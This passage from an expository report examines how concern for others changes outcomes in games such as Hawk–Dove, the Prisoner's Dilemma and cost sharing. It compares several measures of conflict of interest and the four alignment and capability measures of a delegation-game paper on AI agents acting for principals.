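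Punishment can also come from anger, without any plan to change future behaviour. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, model a group whose members contribute to a shared project once and can then pay to punish each other. Each member has a level of altruism a and a level of reciprocity λ, which makes them value others' payoffs more if those others contribute a lot and less if they contribute little. With contributions running from 0 to 1, a member escapes punishment by contributing at least

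½(1 − a/λ).

More altruism therefore lowers the minimum contribution people need to make to avoid punishment. For some range of a, everyone contributes exactly this minimum, so contributions fall as altruism rises.

Suppose λ = 0.15 and each unit of effort returns 0.2 to the person who makes it. Members with no altruism contribute 0.5. As a rises to 0.09, contributions fall to 0.2, which is what selfish people would contribute if nobody punished. Nobody is actually punished in this range, so the group loses contributions without saving anything on punishment. Above 0.09, contributions rise again because members care about the benefit to others, but they reach only about 0.39 even at a = 1. This is partly because altruists put weight a on the average payoff of the other members, not on the total.

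The result also depends on people punishing out of hostility. Hwang and Bowles support this assumption with an experiment by Fudenberg and Pathak, in which people paid to punish low contributors who wouldn't find out until the experiment was over. They also cite a study of American students by Carpenter and colleagues, in which an increase of one standard deviation in altruism was associated with a small drop in spending on punishment, of 0.13 standard deviations. Hwang and Bowles acknowledge that the effect could weaken or reverse if altruists became angrier on behalf of the people a free rider had harmed, or if they punished to improve future behaviour.

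## When does more concern for the other reduce conflict, and when does it add to it?

Altruists who are reluctant to punish can find it harder to enforce a deal. But concern has its clearest benefit in a fight over a prize, where reluctance to hurt the other player saves both from injury.

### Fighting over a prize

Hawk–Dove is the version of Chicken that biologists use to study animal contests. Two animals want a prize worth V, and each can fight for it (hawk) or back down (dove). *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* gives the usual payoffs, in which two doves share the prize and a hawk takes all of it from a dove. When two hawks fight, injury lowers the loser's payoff by C, so each averages (V − C)/2. If C is larger than V, selfish players have a mixed equilibrium in which each plays hawk with probability V/C.

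Now let both players have concern weight α. Playing hawk instead of dove moves V/2 from the other player to oneself, whatever the other does, and this is worth (1 − α)V/2. If the other is also a hawk, it costs each player a further C/2 on average, which lowers utility by (1 + α)C/2. The two effects balance when the other plays hawk with probability

(1 − α)V/((1 + α)C).

Concern therefore lowers the value of winning and raises the cost of fighting. With V = 4 and C = 6:

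| α | Chance that each plays hawk | Chance of a fight | Average material payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 44% | 0.67 |
| 1/4 | 0.40 | 16% | 1.52 |
| 1/2 | 0.22 | 5% | 1.85 |
| 3/4 | 0.10 | 1% | 1.97 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 2.00 |

Most of the benefit comes at low values of α, and by α = 1/2 fights are rare. The conflict of interest persists at much higher values. At α = 1/2, each player values taking the whole prize at 4 and giving it up at 2, so each still wants the other to back down. If the value of the prize, V, exceeds the harm from injury, C, selfish players always fight, and players with some concern for each other do too until α exceeds (V − C)/(V + C).

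Mutual yielding becomes an equilibrium here only at α = 1. The logarithmic formula of Xu and colleagues puts the threshold lower. They chose logarithms because maximising the total can demand extreme sacrifices, such as making a healthy person give a kidney to a stranger. Their threshold for mutual cooperation is

(log T − log R)/(log R − log S),

where the linear model has (T − R)/(R − S). Adding 2 to each Hawk–Dove payoff, to make them all positive, gives 4 each for sharing, 6 and 2 when one backs down, and 1 each for a fight. The logarithmic threshold is then about 0.58 (or 0.85 if we add 10 instead of 2), and above it the contest is over. So the two formulas disagree in Hawk–Dove, as they did in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

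Xu and colleagues' general definition subtracts the lowest possible payoff from every payoff. This leaves no choice of constant, but it makes the lowest payoff zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the lowest payoff is the one for cooperating alone, so taken literally, any positive α would be enough for mutual cooperation. Their threshold analysis avoids this by assuming that all payoffs are already positive.

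For games that unfold over time, Xu and colleagues apply the logarithm to each agent's expected total payoff over the whole game, which allows for turn-taking. Two agents who alternate between hawk and dove end up with similar totals, even though each encounter is unequal.

### What a contract can't specify

Concern can also help when a contract can't enforce effort. Suppose a contract can make Ann and Ben turn up for a joint project, but nobody can verify how hard they work or what the work achieved. Working hard takes effort worth 3 and produces 2 for each of them. If they are selfish, neither works hard, because the worker would lose 1 overall. If α is above 1/2, both work hard, because the other's gain of 2, weighted by α, outweighs the worker's own net loss of 1. Each then ends up 1 better off than if neither had worked hard.

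*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory around cases like this. Each agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff, which includes its own. With two players, this equals a concern weight of α = λ/(1 + λ), so λ = 1 corresponds to α = 1/2, and α is always below 1.

In Huang and colleagues' model, a contract divides the states of the world into groups and can't distinguish between states in the same group. If the best joint action varies within a group, no single rule is best for all of its states. They prove that, in this case, every available contract leaves selfish agents short of the largest expected total, even if the agents always play the best equilibrium the contract allows. Agents with a high enough λ can reach that total, because the outcome with the largest total becomes an equilibrium for them.

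The proof relies on the strong assumption that, under every available contract, there is a positive probability of a state in which no outcome with the largest total is a selfish equilibrium. The shortfall follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the theorem matters to the extent that real contracts satisfy it. Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption fails when contracts are complete, or when unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome.

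Huang and colleagues also claim that concern can benefit each agent individually, in the sense that every agent ends up with more than in the best selfish equilibrium. This holds in what they call a strict social dilemma, where defecting is always better for the defector, cooperating always raises the total, and everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If all agents care enough to cooperate, they all gain. But the model gives everyone the same λ. If only Ann works hard on the project, she loses 1 and Ben gains 2. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless agents can verify each other's cooperativeness.

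Their other reassurance is that concern can't destabilise an efficient equilibrium. This is easy to check for any α from 0 to 1, because a player's utility can be written as

(1 − α) × own payoff + α × total payoff.

At a selfish equilibrium, no player can raise their own payoff by changing strategy alone. If the equilibrium also has the largest total payoff, no change can raise the total, so a player who also cares about others has no reason to change strategy.

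"Efficient" here means with the largest total, which is narrower than on the Pareto frontier. In the earlier example where Ann could give up $1 so that Ben got $3, keeping the dollar was also on the frontier, but a caring Ann would not keep it. The result also doesn't rule out that concern creates new, worse equilibria.

Huang and colleagues tested prosocial language-model agents in Prisoner's Dilemmas and Stag Hunts, some with hidden effort, and in a simulation where agents share a limited resource. In the simulation, prosocial agents earned more collectively, overused the resource less and sustained it more often, with every type of contract and every model. Neither the Prisoner's Dilemma nor the Stag Hunt is a bargaining problem, so those two games can't test whether prosocial agents would agree on a division.

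### Bad equilibria that selfish players don't have

Corts (2006), in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare*, makes two objections to the idea that altruism improves welfare. First, altruists can have coordination problems where selfish players have none. Second, even without such problems, players who care somewhat about each other, but more about themselves, can end up with lower total welfare than selfish players.

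An exam graded on a curve illustrates the coordination problem. Studying helps a student learn, but it also lowers the mark of a friend who hasn't studied. (The payoffs in this example and the next are our own.)

| | Ben studies | Ben doesn't study |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann studies** | 5, 5 | 4, 0 |
| **Ann doesn't study** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

Selfish students both study, since studying gives each of them 5 rather than 0 if the other studies, and 4 rather than 3 if the other doesn't. Now suppose α = 1/2 and Ann expects Ben not to study. Her utility is 4 if she studies and 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 if she doesn't, so she doesn't study, because she doesn't want to ruin his mark. Ben reasons the same way, so neither studying is also an equilibrium, as it is whenever α is at least 1/3.

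The danger is smaller than it looks from the list of equilibria. At α = 1/2, Ann should study if she thinks there is at least a 1 in 12 chance that Ben will. Even at α = 1, a 1 in 4 chance is enough. Both friends also agree that studying together is better, so a short conversation would probably be enough for them to agree to do it.

Corts's other objection is harder to resolve by letting the agents talk to each other. Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbours, and Ann can lend Ben her speakers, which lowers her payoff by 1. Ben can stay in or throw a party, and a party lowers Ann's payoff by 7 because she loses sleep.

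| | Ben stays in | Ben throws a party |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps the speakers** | 8, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Ann lends the speakers** | 7, 6 | 0, 10 |

If both are selfish, Ann keeps the speakers and Ben stays in, because a party without good music isn't worth the trouble. Their payoffs total 11. At α = 1/2, Ann lends the speakers regardless of what she expects Ben to do. With the speakers, Ben gains 4 by throwing a party and Ann loses 7. Ben counts her loss as only 3.5, so he throws the party. This is the only equilibrium, and its payoffs total 10.

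If α is above 4/7, Ann still lends the speakers but Ben stays in, and the total rises to 13. Moderate concern was enough to make Ann lend the speakers but not enough to stop Ben from holding the party. The party isn't costly conflict as this report defines it, because Ben gets 10 from it and would get less from any other outcome, so no outcome is better for both players. Moderate concern still lowered the total, by making the division much worse for Ann.

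### The worst equilibrium in a class of games

Computer scientists use the price of anarchy to measure how bad equilibria can be. This is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium is optimal. For a class of games, the price of anarchy is the highest value of any game in the class.

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, calculate how the price of anarchy changes with altruism in several classes of games. When the social cost is the sum of the players' costs, their altruism parameter is the same as α. In congestion games, players choose resources, such as roads, that become more costly as more players use them. In cost-sharing games, the users of a resource split its fixed cost equally. In utility games, players choose resources with diminishing returns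 for society, and the ratio compares welfare instead of cost.

| Class of games | Formula | α = 0 | α = 1/2 | α near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion games with linear costs | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Cost sharing between two players | 2/(1 − α) | 2 | 4 | No limit |
| Utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Congestion games where everyone picks one resource from the same list | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

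As altruism increases, the worst case gets worse in the first two classes, stays the same in utility games, and improves in the simplest congestion games. That improvement applies only to pure equilibria, because mixed equilibria in those games can be almost twice as bad as the optimum at any level of altruism. Chen and colleagues credit the formulas for both kinds of congestion game to earlier work by Caragiannis and others.

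In cost sharing, concern for the other can keep two people in an overpriced plan. Suppose Ann and Ben split a subscription that costs $70, although an equally good one costs $20. If Ann switches alone, she pays $20 instead of $35 and saves $15, but Ben's bill goes up by $35. A selfish Ann would switch. At α = 1/2, she counts Ben's extra $35 as $17.50, which is more than she would save, so she stays. Ben stays for the same reason. Selfish friends would tolerate a shared plan costing up to $40, while Ann and Ben would tolerate one costing up to $80, four times the best price.

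The same reluctance to disturb others can also make good outcomes more stable. Sharing the $20 plan is also an equilibrium, and it is more stable than it is among selfish friends. Chen and colleagues also bound the price of stability, which is the cost of the best equilibrium divided by the optimal cost. For linear congestion games, their upper bound is 2/(1 + α), which falls from 2 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1.

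The price of anarchy doesn't show how outcomes in a particular game change as people care more about each other. Each value of α has its own worst game, so outcomes in a typical game could improve while the worst case deteriorates.

### Altruists in a mixed population

Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, ask when adding altruists to a large selfish population can lower its average payoff. Members of the population meet at random and play a symmetric game with two actions. The altruists care only about the total. If a fraction u of the population cooperates, the average payoff is

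W(u) = (R + P − S − T)u² + (S + T − 2P)u + P.

Hill and colleagues prove that adding altruists can lower the average payoff in equilibrium only if this curve is convex, meaning that R + P is larger than S + T, and there are enough altruists.

One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 21 if both cooperate and 20 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 22. Cooperating with a defector, rather than defecting, lowers the pair's total payoff from 40 to 23, while cooperating with a cooperator raises it from 23 to 42. Altruists who value the pair's total are therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting when about 47% of the population cooperates. At that point the average payoff is about 16, which is 20% below what everyone would get by defecting.

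That balance is fragile, because every altruist would want to cooperate if slightly more people did. But the harm doesn't depend on it. Suppose 60% of the population are altruists and all of them cooperate. None wants to change, since enough others are cooperating for each altruist's cooperation to raise the total. The altruists average 13, the selfish members average 21.2, and the population as a whole averages 16.3. Cooperation by all the altruists raises the average above 20 only when they make up more than about 94% of the population. (If everyone started out defecting, the altruists would keep defecting and do no harm.)

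The condition R + P > S + T is the same as P − S > T − R, which means that fear (P − S) is larger than greed (T − R). Altruists can therefore lower the total in this model only when fear is larger than greed. Under the same condition, moderate concern turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt rather than Chicken.

The exam and Hawk–Dove also fit this pattern. In the exam, R + P − S − T is 4, so altruism can go wrong. In Hawk–Dove the value is −C/2, so altruism doesn't put the total payoff at risk, though the players still disagree about who should have the prize. The condition doesn't cover Ann's speakers, because that game isn't symmetric.

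### Do relatives fight less?

Natural selection can favour animals that act as if they care about their kin, so conflicts between relatives offer a way to test some of the effects of concern for the other. In *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012) note that higher relatedness favours less escalation in the Hawk–Dove game. In their model, relatedness r measures how much more likely than chance two opponents are to share a genotype.

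The size of the effect depends on how genes control behaviour. If a gene sets the probability of playing hawk, the equilibrium probability is the formula above with r in place of α. If each animal is always a hawk or always a dove, the equilibrium share of hawks is V/C − r/(1 − r), or zero when that is negative. With V = 4 and C = 6, the two versions give:

| r | Hawk play if animals can mix | Fights | Hawks if animals can't mix | Fights |
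|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 44% | 67% | 44% |
| 1/4 | 40% | 16% | 33% | 17% |
| 1/2 | 22% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

At r = 1/4, animals that can't mix include fewer hawks but have slightly more fights, because hawks tend to meet other hawks.

Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, explain why relatedness isn't simply a concern weight. Hamilton's "inclusive fitness" counts only the effects an animal itself has on its relatives, not everything the relatives receive. Against an opponent whose strategy is fixed, the difference is a constant, so both ways of counting favour the same action. But a relative with the same gene may also behave the same way, and neither allows for this. When animals can randomise between actions, a new gene changes behaviour only occasionally, and the problem becomes negligible. Levin and Grafen prove that, in this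 case, animals at equilibrium maximise inclusive fitness.

Aggression also depends on what animals know about each other. Baker and colleagues add "eavesdroppers", which attack opponents that lost their last fight and avoid those that won. Winning now deters future opponents, so there is generally more aggression than without eavesdropping. Relatedness still reduces aggression, and only doves remain at high relatedness in the version where animals can't mix.

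Fig wasps are difficult to reconcile with the prediction that relatives fight less. In *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives*, West, Pen and Griffin describe species whose wingless males mate only inside the fruit where they hatched. In some of these species, males have armoured bodies and mandibles large enough to cut off a rival's head. If only a few females lay eggs in a fruit, the males inside are close relatives. Yet West and colleagues report that, across species, closer relatedness was not associated with fewer injuries.

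This finding comes from a comparison of 25 species. The researchers scored each male's injuries from 0.5 for a lost antenna to a maximum of 8, and estimated relatedness from the ratio of males to females. After allowing for shared ancestry, relatedness explained about 6% of the variation in average injury, which could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The number of females developing in a fruit explained 28% (p = 0.03), with fewer injuries where there were more females to mate with. Female numbers were more weakly linked to the share of males with severe injuries (p = 0.10). The study had only 16 independent comparisons between branches of the family tree, so it could have missed a modest effect of relatedness.

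West and colleagues attribute the result to local competition. A fruit contains a limited number of females, so any matings one male gains are lost by other males in the fruit, who are on average just as closely related to him. Similarly, the matings an injured male loses go to other related males in the fruit. This is the fixed-total case, in which anything short of full concern leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. Hawk–Dove predicts less fighting among relatives because an injury in that game is a loss to the pair that nobody else recovers.

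In *Fighting in fig wasps*, Cook, Reuter and colleagues list other reasons why average relatedness might not predict fighting. Brothers may never share a fruit, males may avoid fighting the brothers they meet, or males may not recognise their kin. Comparing average injuries across species can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### What separates the two groups of results

Part of the disagreement is about which equilibrium to consider. Huang and colleagues compare the best equilibria, while the price of anarchy and the exam example are about the worst. More concern can improve one and worsen the other in the same game, as it does in the shared subscription example.

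The effect of concern also depends on whether helping raises the total payoff whatever the other players do. As α approaches 1, a player's own payoff counts for less and the total for more. If helping always raises the total, strong enough concern makes helping the best reply to any choice by the others, so every equilibrium in which a player doesn't help disappears. Huang and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a social dilemma. They use the definition to set aside results where concern does harm in congestion games, because the best road to take depends on which roads other drivers choose.

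| Situation | Does helping or yielding raise the total? | Effect of strong concern, below α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | Always | Only mutual cooperation remains |
| Hidden effort | Always | Both work hard |
| Hawk–Dove | Only against a hawk | Fights become rare, but the contest remains |
| Exam | Only if the other studies too | Neither studying becomes an equilibrium |
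| Shared subscription | Only if the other switches too | Worse plans can survive |
| Matings within one fruit | Never, if the total is fixed | None |

Passing this test isn't enough if concern is only moderate. Lending the speakers and staying in both always raise the total, but at α = 1/2 only Ann did her part. Concern also has to be widespread. In Hill and colleagues' example, a majority of altruists could still leave the population worse off than if everyone were selfish.

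In the exam and subscription examples, things go wrong even though Ann and Ben have no conflict of interest over the equilibria, so both would welcome a chance to talk first. Talking helps less in Hawk–Dove. Concern makes a fight unlikely there, but if an agreement gives one player the whole prize, the other would rather reverse it.

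## Can cooperation and conflict be measured separately?

In Hawk–Dove, moderate concern made fights rare while each player still wanted the other to back down. With a single score from "opposed" to "aligned", that would have to count as either a large change or none. Researchers have proposed several such scores, which give different results even for simple games.

### Correlating the payoffs

The two ends of the scale, pure conflict and pure common interest, seem easy to define. One way to place the games in between is to correlate the two players' payoffs across the cells of the payoff table. The correlation is −1 if the payoffs always add up to the same total and 1 if they are always equal.

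Counting every cell equally is a problem because it gives weight to cells that nobody would choose. Suppose Ann and Ben each show a coin. She wins a dollar from him if the coins match, and he wins one from her if they don't. Ann can also throw both their wallets into a river, which costs them $10 each.

| | Ben shows heads | Ben shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Ann shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
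| **Ann throws the wallets away** | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |

Ann would never choose the last row, because the worst she can do by showing a coin is lose $1. Yet adding that row changes the correlation from −1 to about 0.94, although the two of them will play exactly as before.

The standard games from the start show the same problem:

| Game | Correlation of payoffs | Do the players disagree over which equilibrium is better? |
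|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.69 | There is only one |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | No |
| Battle of the Sexes | 0.64 | Yes |
| Chicken, crash worth −2 each | 0.20 | Yes |
| Chicken, crash worth −10 each | 0.95 | Yes |

Chicken with a bad crash scores as almost perfectly harmonious because both drivers want so strongly to avoid it. Stag Hunt scores much lower, even though its players agree about which equilibrium is better.

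Raw payoffs may still help predict what people do. Zizzo, in *On the Measurement of Harmony in Normal Form Games*, reviews evidence that cooperation is more common in games where the players' interests are more harmonious. Zizzo and Tan (2011), in *Game harmony*, tested simple harmony measures on well-known and randomly generated games and deliberately left out equilibrium analysis. But a measure that predicts cooperation fairly well across many games can still be a poor guide to whether two players want different deals.

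A game can also belong at both ends of the scale. *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes the case where both players get 1 in every cell. Their payoffs are always equal and always add up to 2. The correlation is undefined because neither payoff varies.

### Scoring what one player does for the other

In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy proposes scoring a player's action instead of the payoff table. Hold Ann's strategy fixed, and find the worst and the best that Ben could do for her. His score is

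(Ann's payoff − worst) / (best − worst).

Ben's score towards Ann is 0 if he did her as much harm as he could and 1 if he did her as much good as he could. The formula doesn't use his own payoffs, and Ann's score towards Ben can differ from his towards her.

| Outcome | Ben's score towards Ann | Ann's score towards Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect | 0 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperate | 1 | 1 |
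| Chicken, Ann stands firm and Ben yields | 1 | 0 |
| Battle of the Sexes, both at the café | 1 | 1 |
| Battle of the Sexes, both at the park | 1 | 1 |

In the Chicken row, the score separates the driver who gave way from the one who didn't, which correlation can't do. But the score rates actions rather than games, so the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 0 or 1 depending on how the players behave, and Ben could score 1 even in the coin game by letting Ann win.

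Kosoy suggests tying the score to the game by assuming that Ben plays a best response, or that both players are in equilibrium. In the coin game's equilibrium, however, Ann shows heads half the time, so nothing Ben does changes her average payoff and the formula gives zero divided by zero. To avoid this, Kosoy proposes letting Ben choose after seeing Ann's strategy.

That remedy doesn't help with Battle of the Sexes. Once Ann is at the café, the best thing Ben can do for her is join her, and the same is true at the park. Both equilibria get perfect scores in both directions, so the scores don't reflect the friends' disagreement about where to meet.

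Other proposals in the discussion have similar problems. One marks the cells that are best for each player given the other's action, then calculates the share of marked cells that are marked for both. A cell marked for both players is a pure equilibrium, so this amounts to counting equilibria. A reply points out that a game equivalent to Battle of the Sexes would then count as 100% aligned. Another proposal measures how altruistic a player would have to be before switching to a different action, much like the thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It rates two hunters who both hunt hare as perfectly aligned, because neither can help the other by switching alone, even though both would prefer to hunt stag together.

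### How much of what they want is impossible?

*Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria* (Hausken, 2007) describes and criticises an index of conflict of interest that the political scientist Robert Axelrod published in 1970. Each player's demand can range from the payoff they would get without an agreement to the most they could get with one. Plotting one player's possible demands against the other's gives a rectangle. Axelrod's index is the share of the rectangle's area made up of pairs of demands that no agreement can satisfy together.

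In Battle of the Sexes, each friend gets 0 if they miss each other and 2 at best, so the rectangle has an area of 4. If the friends can use lotteries, the impossible pairs form a triangle with corners at (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2). Its area is 1/2, so the index is 1/8.

Now apply it to Ann and Ben dividing a fixed total of 1, with no agreement worth 0 to both. At concern weight α, a player who gets everything has a utility of 1, and a player who gets nothing has a utility of α. The frontier is a straight line from (1, α) to (α, 1). The rectangle is a square with an area of 1, and the impossible pairs form a triangle with two sides of length 1 − α. The index is therefore

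(1 − α)²/2.

| α | Axelrod's index | Correlation of utilities across splits | Splits ranked in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −1 | All |
| 1/2 | 0.125 | −1 | All |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | −1 | All |
| 1 | 0 | Undefined | None |

Raising α from 0 to 1/2 cuts the index by three quarters, but Ann and Ben still rank every pair of splits in opposite order. The correlation stays the same until α = 1, where it becomes undefined because each of them values all splits equally.

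Both measures are correct here. Correlation captures the direction of the players' preferences, and Axelrod's index captures their intensity, meaning how much the choice between agreements matters compared with reaching one at all. At α = 1/2, a player values the worst split half as much as the best one, whereas a selfish player values it no more than failing to agree.

Intensity is the better guide to whether Ann will spend her afternoon arguing, but a poor one to the division she will end up with. When binding threats and side payments were possible, players with equal concern for each other reached the same settlement in dollars as selfish players would, however small the index had become.

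### Hausken's criticism

Axelrod expected more conflict of interest to make conflictful behaviour more likely. Hausken argues that this doesn't follow, because Axelrod's index of conflict of interest doesn't account for strategy. The index depends on an unreachable point at which both players get their best payoff. Hausken thinks a measure should depend only on the two equilibria the players might settle on and the outcome if both hold out.

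Axelrod and Hausken disagree most sharply about how a worse outcome without agreement should affect measured conflict. In Axelrod's index, it enlarges the rectangle and so lowers the measured conflict. Hausken thinks it should raise the measured conflict, because if Ben would suffer badly from a clash, he is more inclined to give way, and Ann, knowing this, will insist more fiercely.

Hausken's alternative gives each player a stubbornness incentive. Ann's is the amount she gains from her preferred equilibrium over Ben's, multiplied by the amount Ben would lose by holding out against her preferred equilibrium. Ben's is the same with the roles reversed. Dividing each incentive by their sum gives two shares, s₁ and s₂, and the measure of conflict is 4s₁s₂.

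Consider two games that both have equilibria at (4, 3) and (3, 4):

| Payoffs if both hold out | Axelrod's index, without lotteries | Hausken's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1/6 | 8/9 |

The two measures rank the games in opposite order. In the second game, the column player loses less from a clash, and Hausken gives that player a 4/9 chance of reaching its preferred equilibrium, compared with 1/9 for the row player.

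Hausken is right that we can't predict how people will behave from conflicting preferences alone, but the claim about costs is doubtful. In Chicken, the drivers crash if neither swerves. If the crash is worth −2 to each driver, Axelrod's index (with lotteries) is 0.22, and in the mixed equilibrium they crash one time in four. If it is worth −10, the index is about 0.02 and they crash one time in a hundred. In that equilibrium, a worse crash makes crashes rarer, as the lower index would lead us to expect.

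Hausken's measure doesn't rise with the severity of a crash either. In every symmetric game the two shares are equal, so the measure is 1 whether the drivers risk a scratch or their lives. Hausken accepts this, and treats equally matched players as in full-scale conflict whether they are fighting over a penny or a trillion dollars. Equal concern also doesn't change the measure. In Battle of the Sexes, raising α from 0 to 1/2 lowers Axelrod's index from 0.125 to 0.02 but leaves Hausken's measure at 1. So the measure captures how evenly matched the players are in a contest over equilibria, and it can be high when little is at stake.

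### Several scores instead of one

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses several measures rather than a single score. In a delegation game, people ("principals") each hand a decision to a machine ("agent"), and the agents then play a game on their behalf. Things can go badly because an agent wants something different from its principal or plays poorly, or because the agents want different things from each other or fail to work together.

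In the example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beach road is worth 2, but if both cars take the same road, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road.

| | Second takes motorway | Second takes beach road |
|---|---|---|
| **First takes motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First takes beach road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

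The motorway is each car's best response to either choice by the other, so both take it and average 3. If they took different roads, they would average 4. If each could have its favourite outcome, they would average 6, but this is impossible. The gap between 3 and 4 is a failure to cooperate. Cooperation cannot close the remaining gap between 4 and 6, because the cars' favourite outcomes are incompatible.

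Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment (IA) | An agent's preferences with its principal's |
| Individual capability (IC) | An agent's payoff with the worst and best it could get against the others' play |
| Collective alignment (CA) | Each agent's preferences with the group's average payoff |
| Collective capability (CC) | The agents' average payoff with their worst equilibrium and their best possible outcome |

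Individual capability is the same kind of fraction as Kosoy's score, but for the agent's own payoff instead of the other player's. Collective capability is 0 if both cars take the motorway and 1 if they split up, whether they do so through a contract, a signal or a norm.

To compare preferences, Sourbut and colleagues put every utility function on a common scale, so that doubling all of an agent's utilities changes nothing. In their experiments, they subtract the average over all outcomes and divide by the size of what remains. For two agents with equally strong preferences, collective alignment then works out to 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation of their payoffs. It therefore has the same weakness as correlation, and Ann's option of throwing away the wallets would raise it from 0 to 0.83. Sourbut and colleagues count all outcomes on purpose, arguing that which outcome the agents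 reach depends on their capabilities and doesn't change how far their preferences agree.

### Whose payoff does the cooperation favour?

Sourbut and colleagues show that perfectly capable agents that share their principals' preferences are guaranteed only to reach an outcome on the principals' Pareto frontier. That outcome may not give the principals the best total, because the agents maximise their own average, which may weigh the principals differently.

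For example, suppose Ann and Ben send assistants to choose between a café, worth 4 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and a park, worth 2 to each. Ann's assistant uses her numbers, while Ben's assistant triples his. Each assistant still ranks the places exactly as its principal does. The assistants choose the park because their total is 2 + 6 = 8 there and 4 + 3 = 7 at the café. But the total for Ann and Ben is 4 at the park and 5 at the café. The assistants have cooperated perfectly, on terms that favour Ben. This is a failure of calibration, which requires the ratio of a principal's scale to its agent's scale to be the same for every principal-agent pair.

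The main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff, ŵ, can fall below the best they could have had, ŵ⋆:

ŵ⋆ − ŵ ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀)] + R.

The first term covers agents whose preferences differ from their principals'. There are n agent-principal pairs, m̂ᵢ is the strength of principal i's preferences, and K is a constant that depends on how strength is measured. The second term covers poor play. Here w⋆ is the agents' best possible average, w₀ is their average in their worst equilibrium, and w_ε is the worst average they can get once individual mistakes are allowed. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals'. R is the remainder for miscalibration, and it is zero if every pair has the same ratio of scales or if the agents all have the same preferences.

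If the passengers want exactly what their cars want and neither car makes mistakes, only the cooperation term is left in the bound. When both cars take the motorway, CC is 0 and the bound is 4 − 3 = 1, which equals the passengers' loss.

The gap between the best possible average and the impossible ideal is at most (K/n) Σ mᵢ(1 − CA), where mᵢ is the strength of agent i's preferences and CA is collective alignment. For the cars, CA is about 0.35 and the bound is about 2.8, while the actual gap is 2. The formula separates the direction of preferences, measured by CA, from their intensity, measured by mᵢ. When Ann and Ben divide a fixed total, CA is 0 at every α below 1, but the strength of their preferences and the gap both shrink in proportion to 1 − α.

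### In what sense are the measures independent?

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut et al., 2024) proves in an appendix that any three of the four measures can stay fixed while the fourth takes any value from 0 to 1 in some game. The proof works because capabilities describe how agents play, so they can vary within the same game, and new utility functions can produce any level of alignment.

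So every combination of the measures is possible, but a change to real agents may still affect more than one of them. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma for selfish principals, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a designer gives each agent a concern weight of 1/2. With the scaling from the experiments, collective alignment rises from 0.08 to 0.38, but individual alignment falls from 1 to 0.75 because each agent now cares about someone its principal doesn't care about.

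High alignment doesn't ensure good results either. Sourbut and colleagues construct single-equilibrium games in which collective alignment approaches 1 while the loss approaches its maximum. They also show that small individual mistakes can ruin the outcome of a game whose equilibria are all ideal. Agents can therefore end up in a very damaging conflict even when their interests are almost fully aligned.

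### Simulations and limits

Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes each, varying one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' average payoff rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the bounds became looser. The simulations are more a check of the mathematics than a test of behaviour, since the researchers selected outcomes that matched the capabilities they had set.

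Measuring real agents would be harder. In a further test on 100 random games, the researchers estimated alignment from a sample of outcomes much more accurately than capability. To judge capability, an observer must know what the agents could have achieved but didn't. Even with non-negative payoffs and observations of the agents acting both alone and together, the method gives only upper limits. The theory also assumes that each principal has one agent and takes no actions itself.

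The cooperation score depends only on the average payoff, which is the most important limit for disputes over shares. The two cars score a perfect 1 whichever one gets the motorway. Collective alignment reflects their disagreement over this, but none of the four measures shows which car got the outcome it preferred.

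## Do AI systems trained to cooperate still fail over the division?

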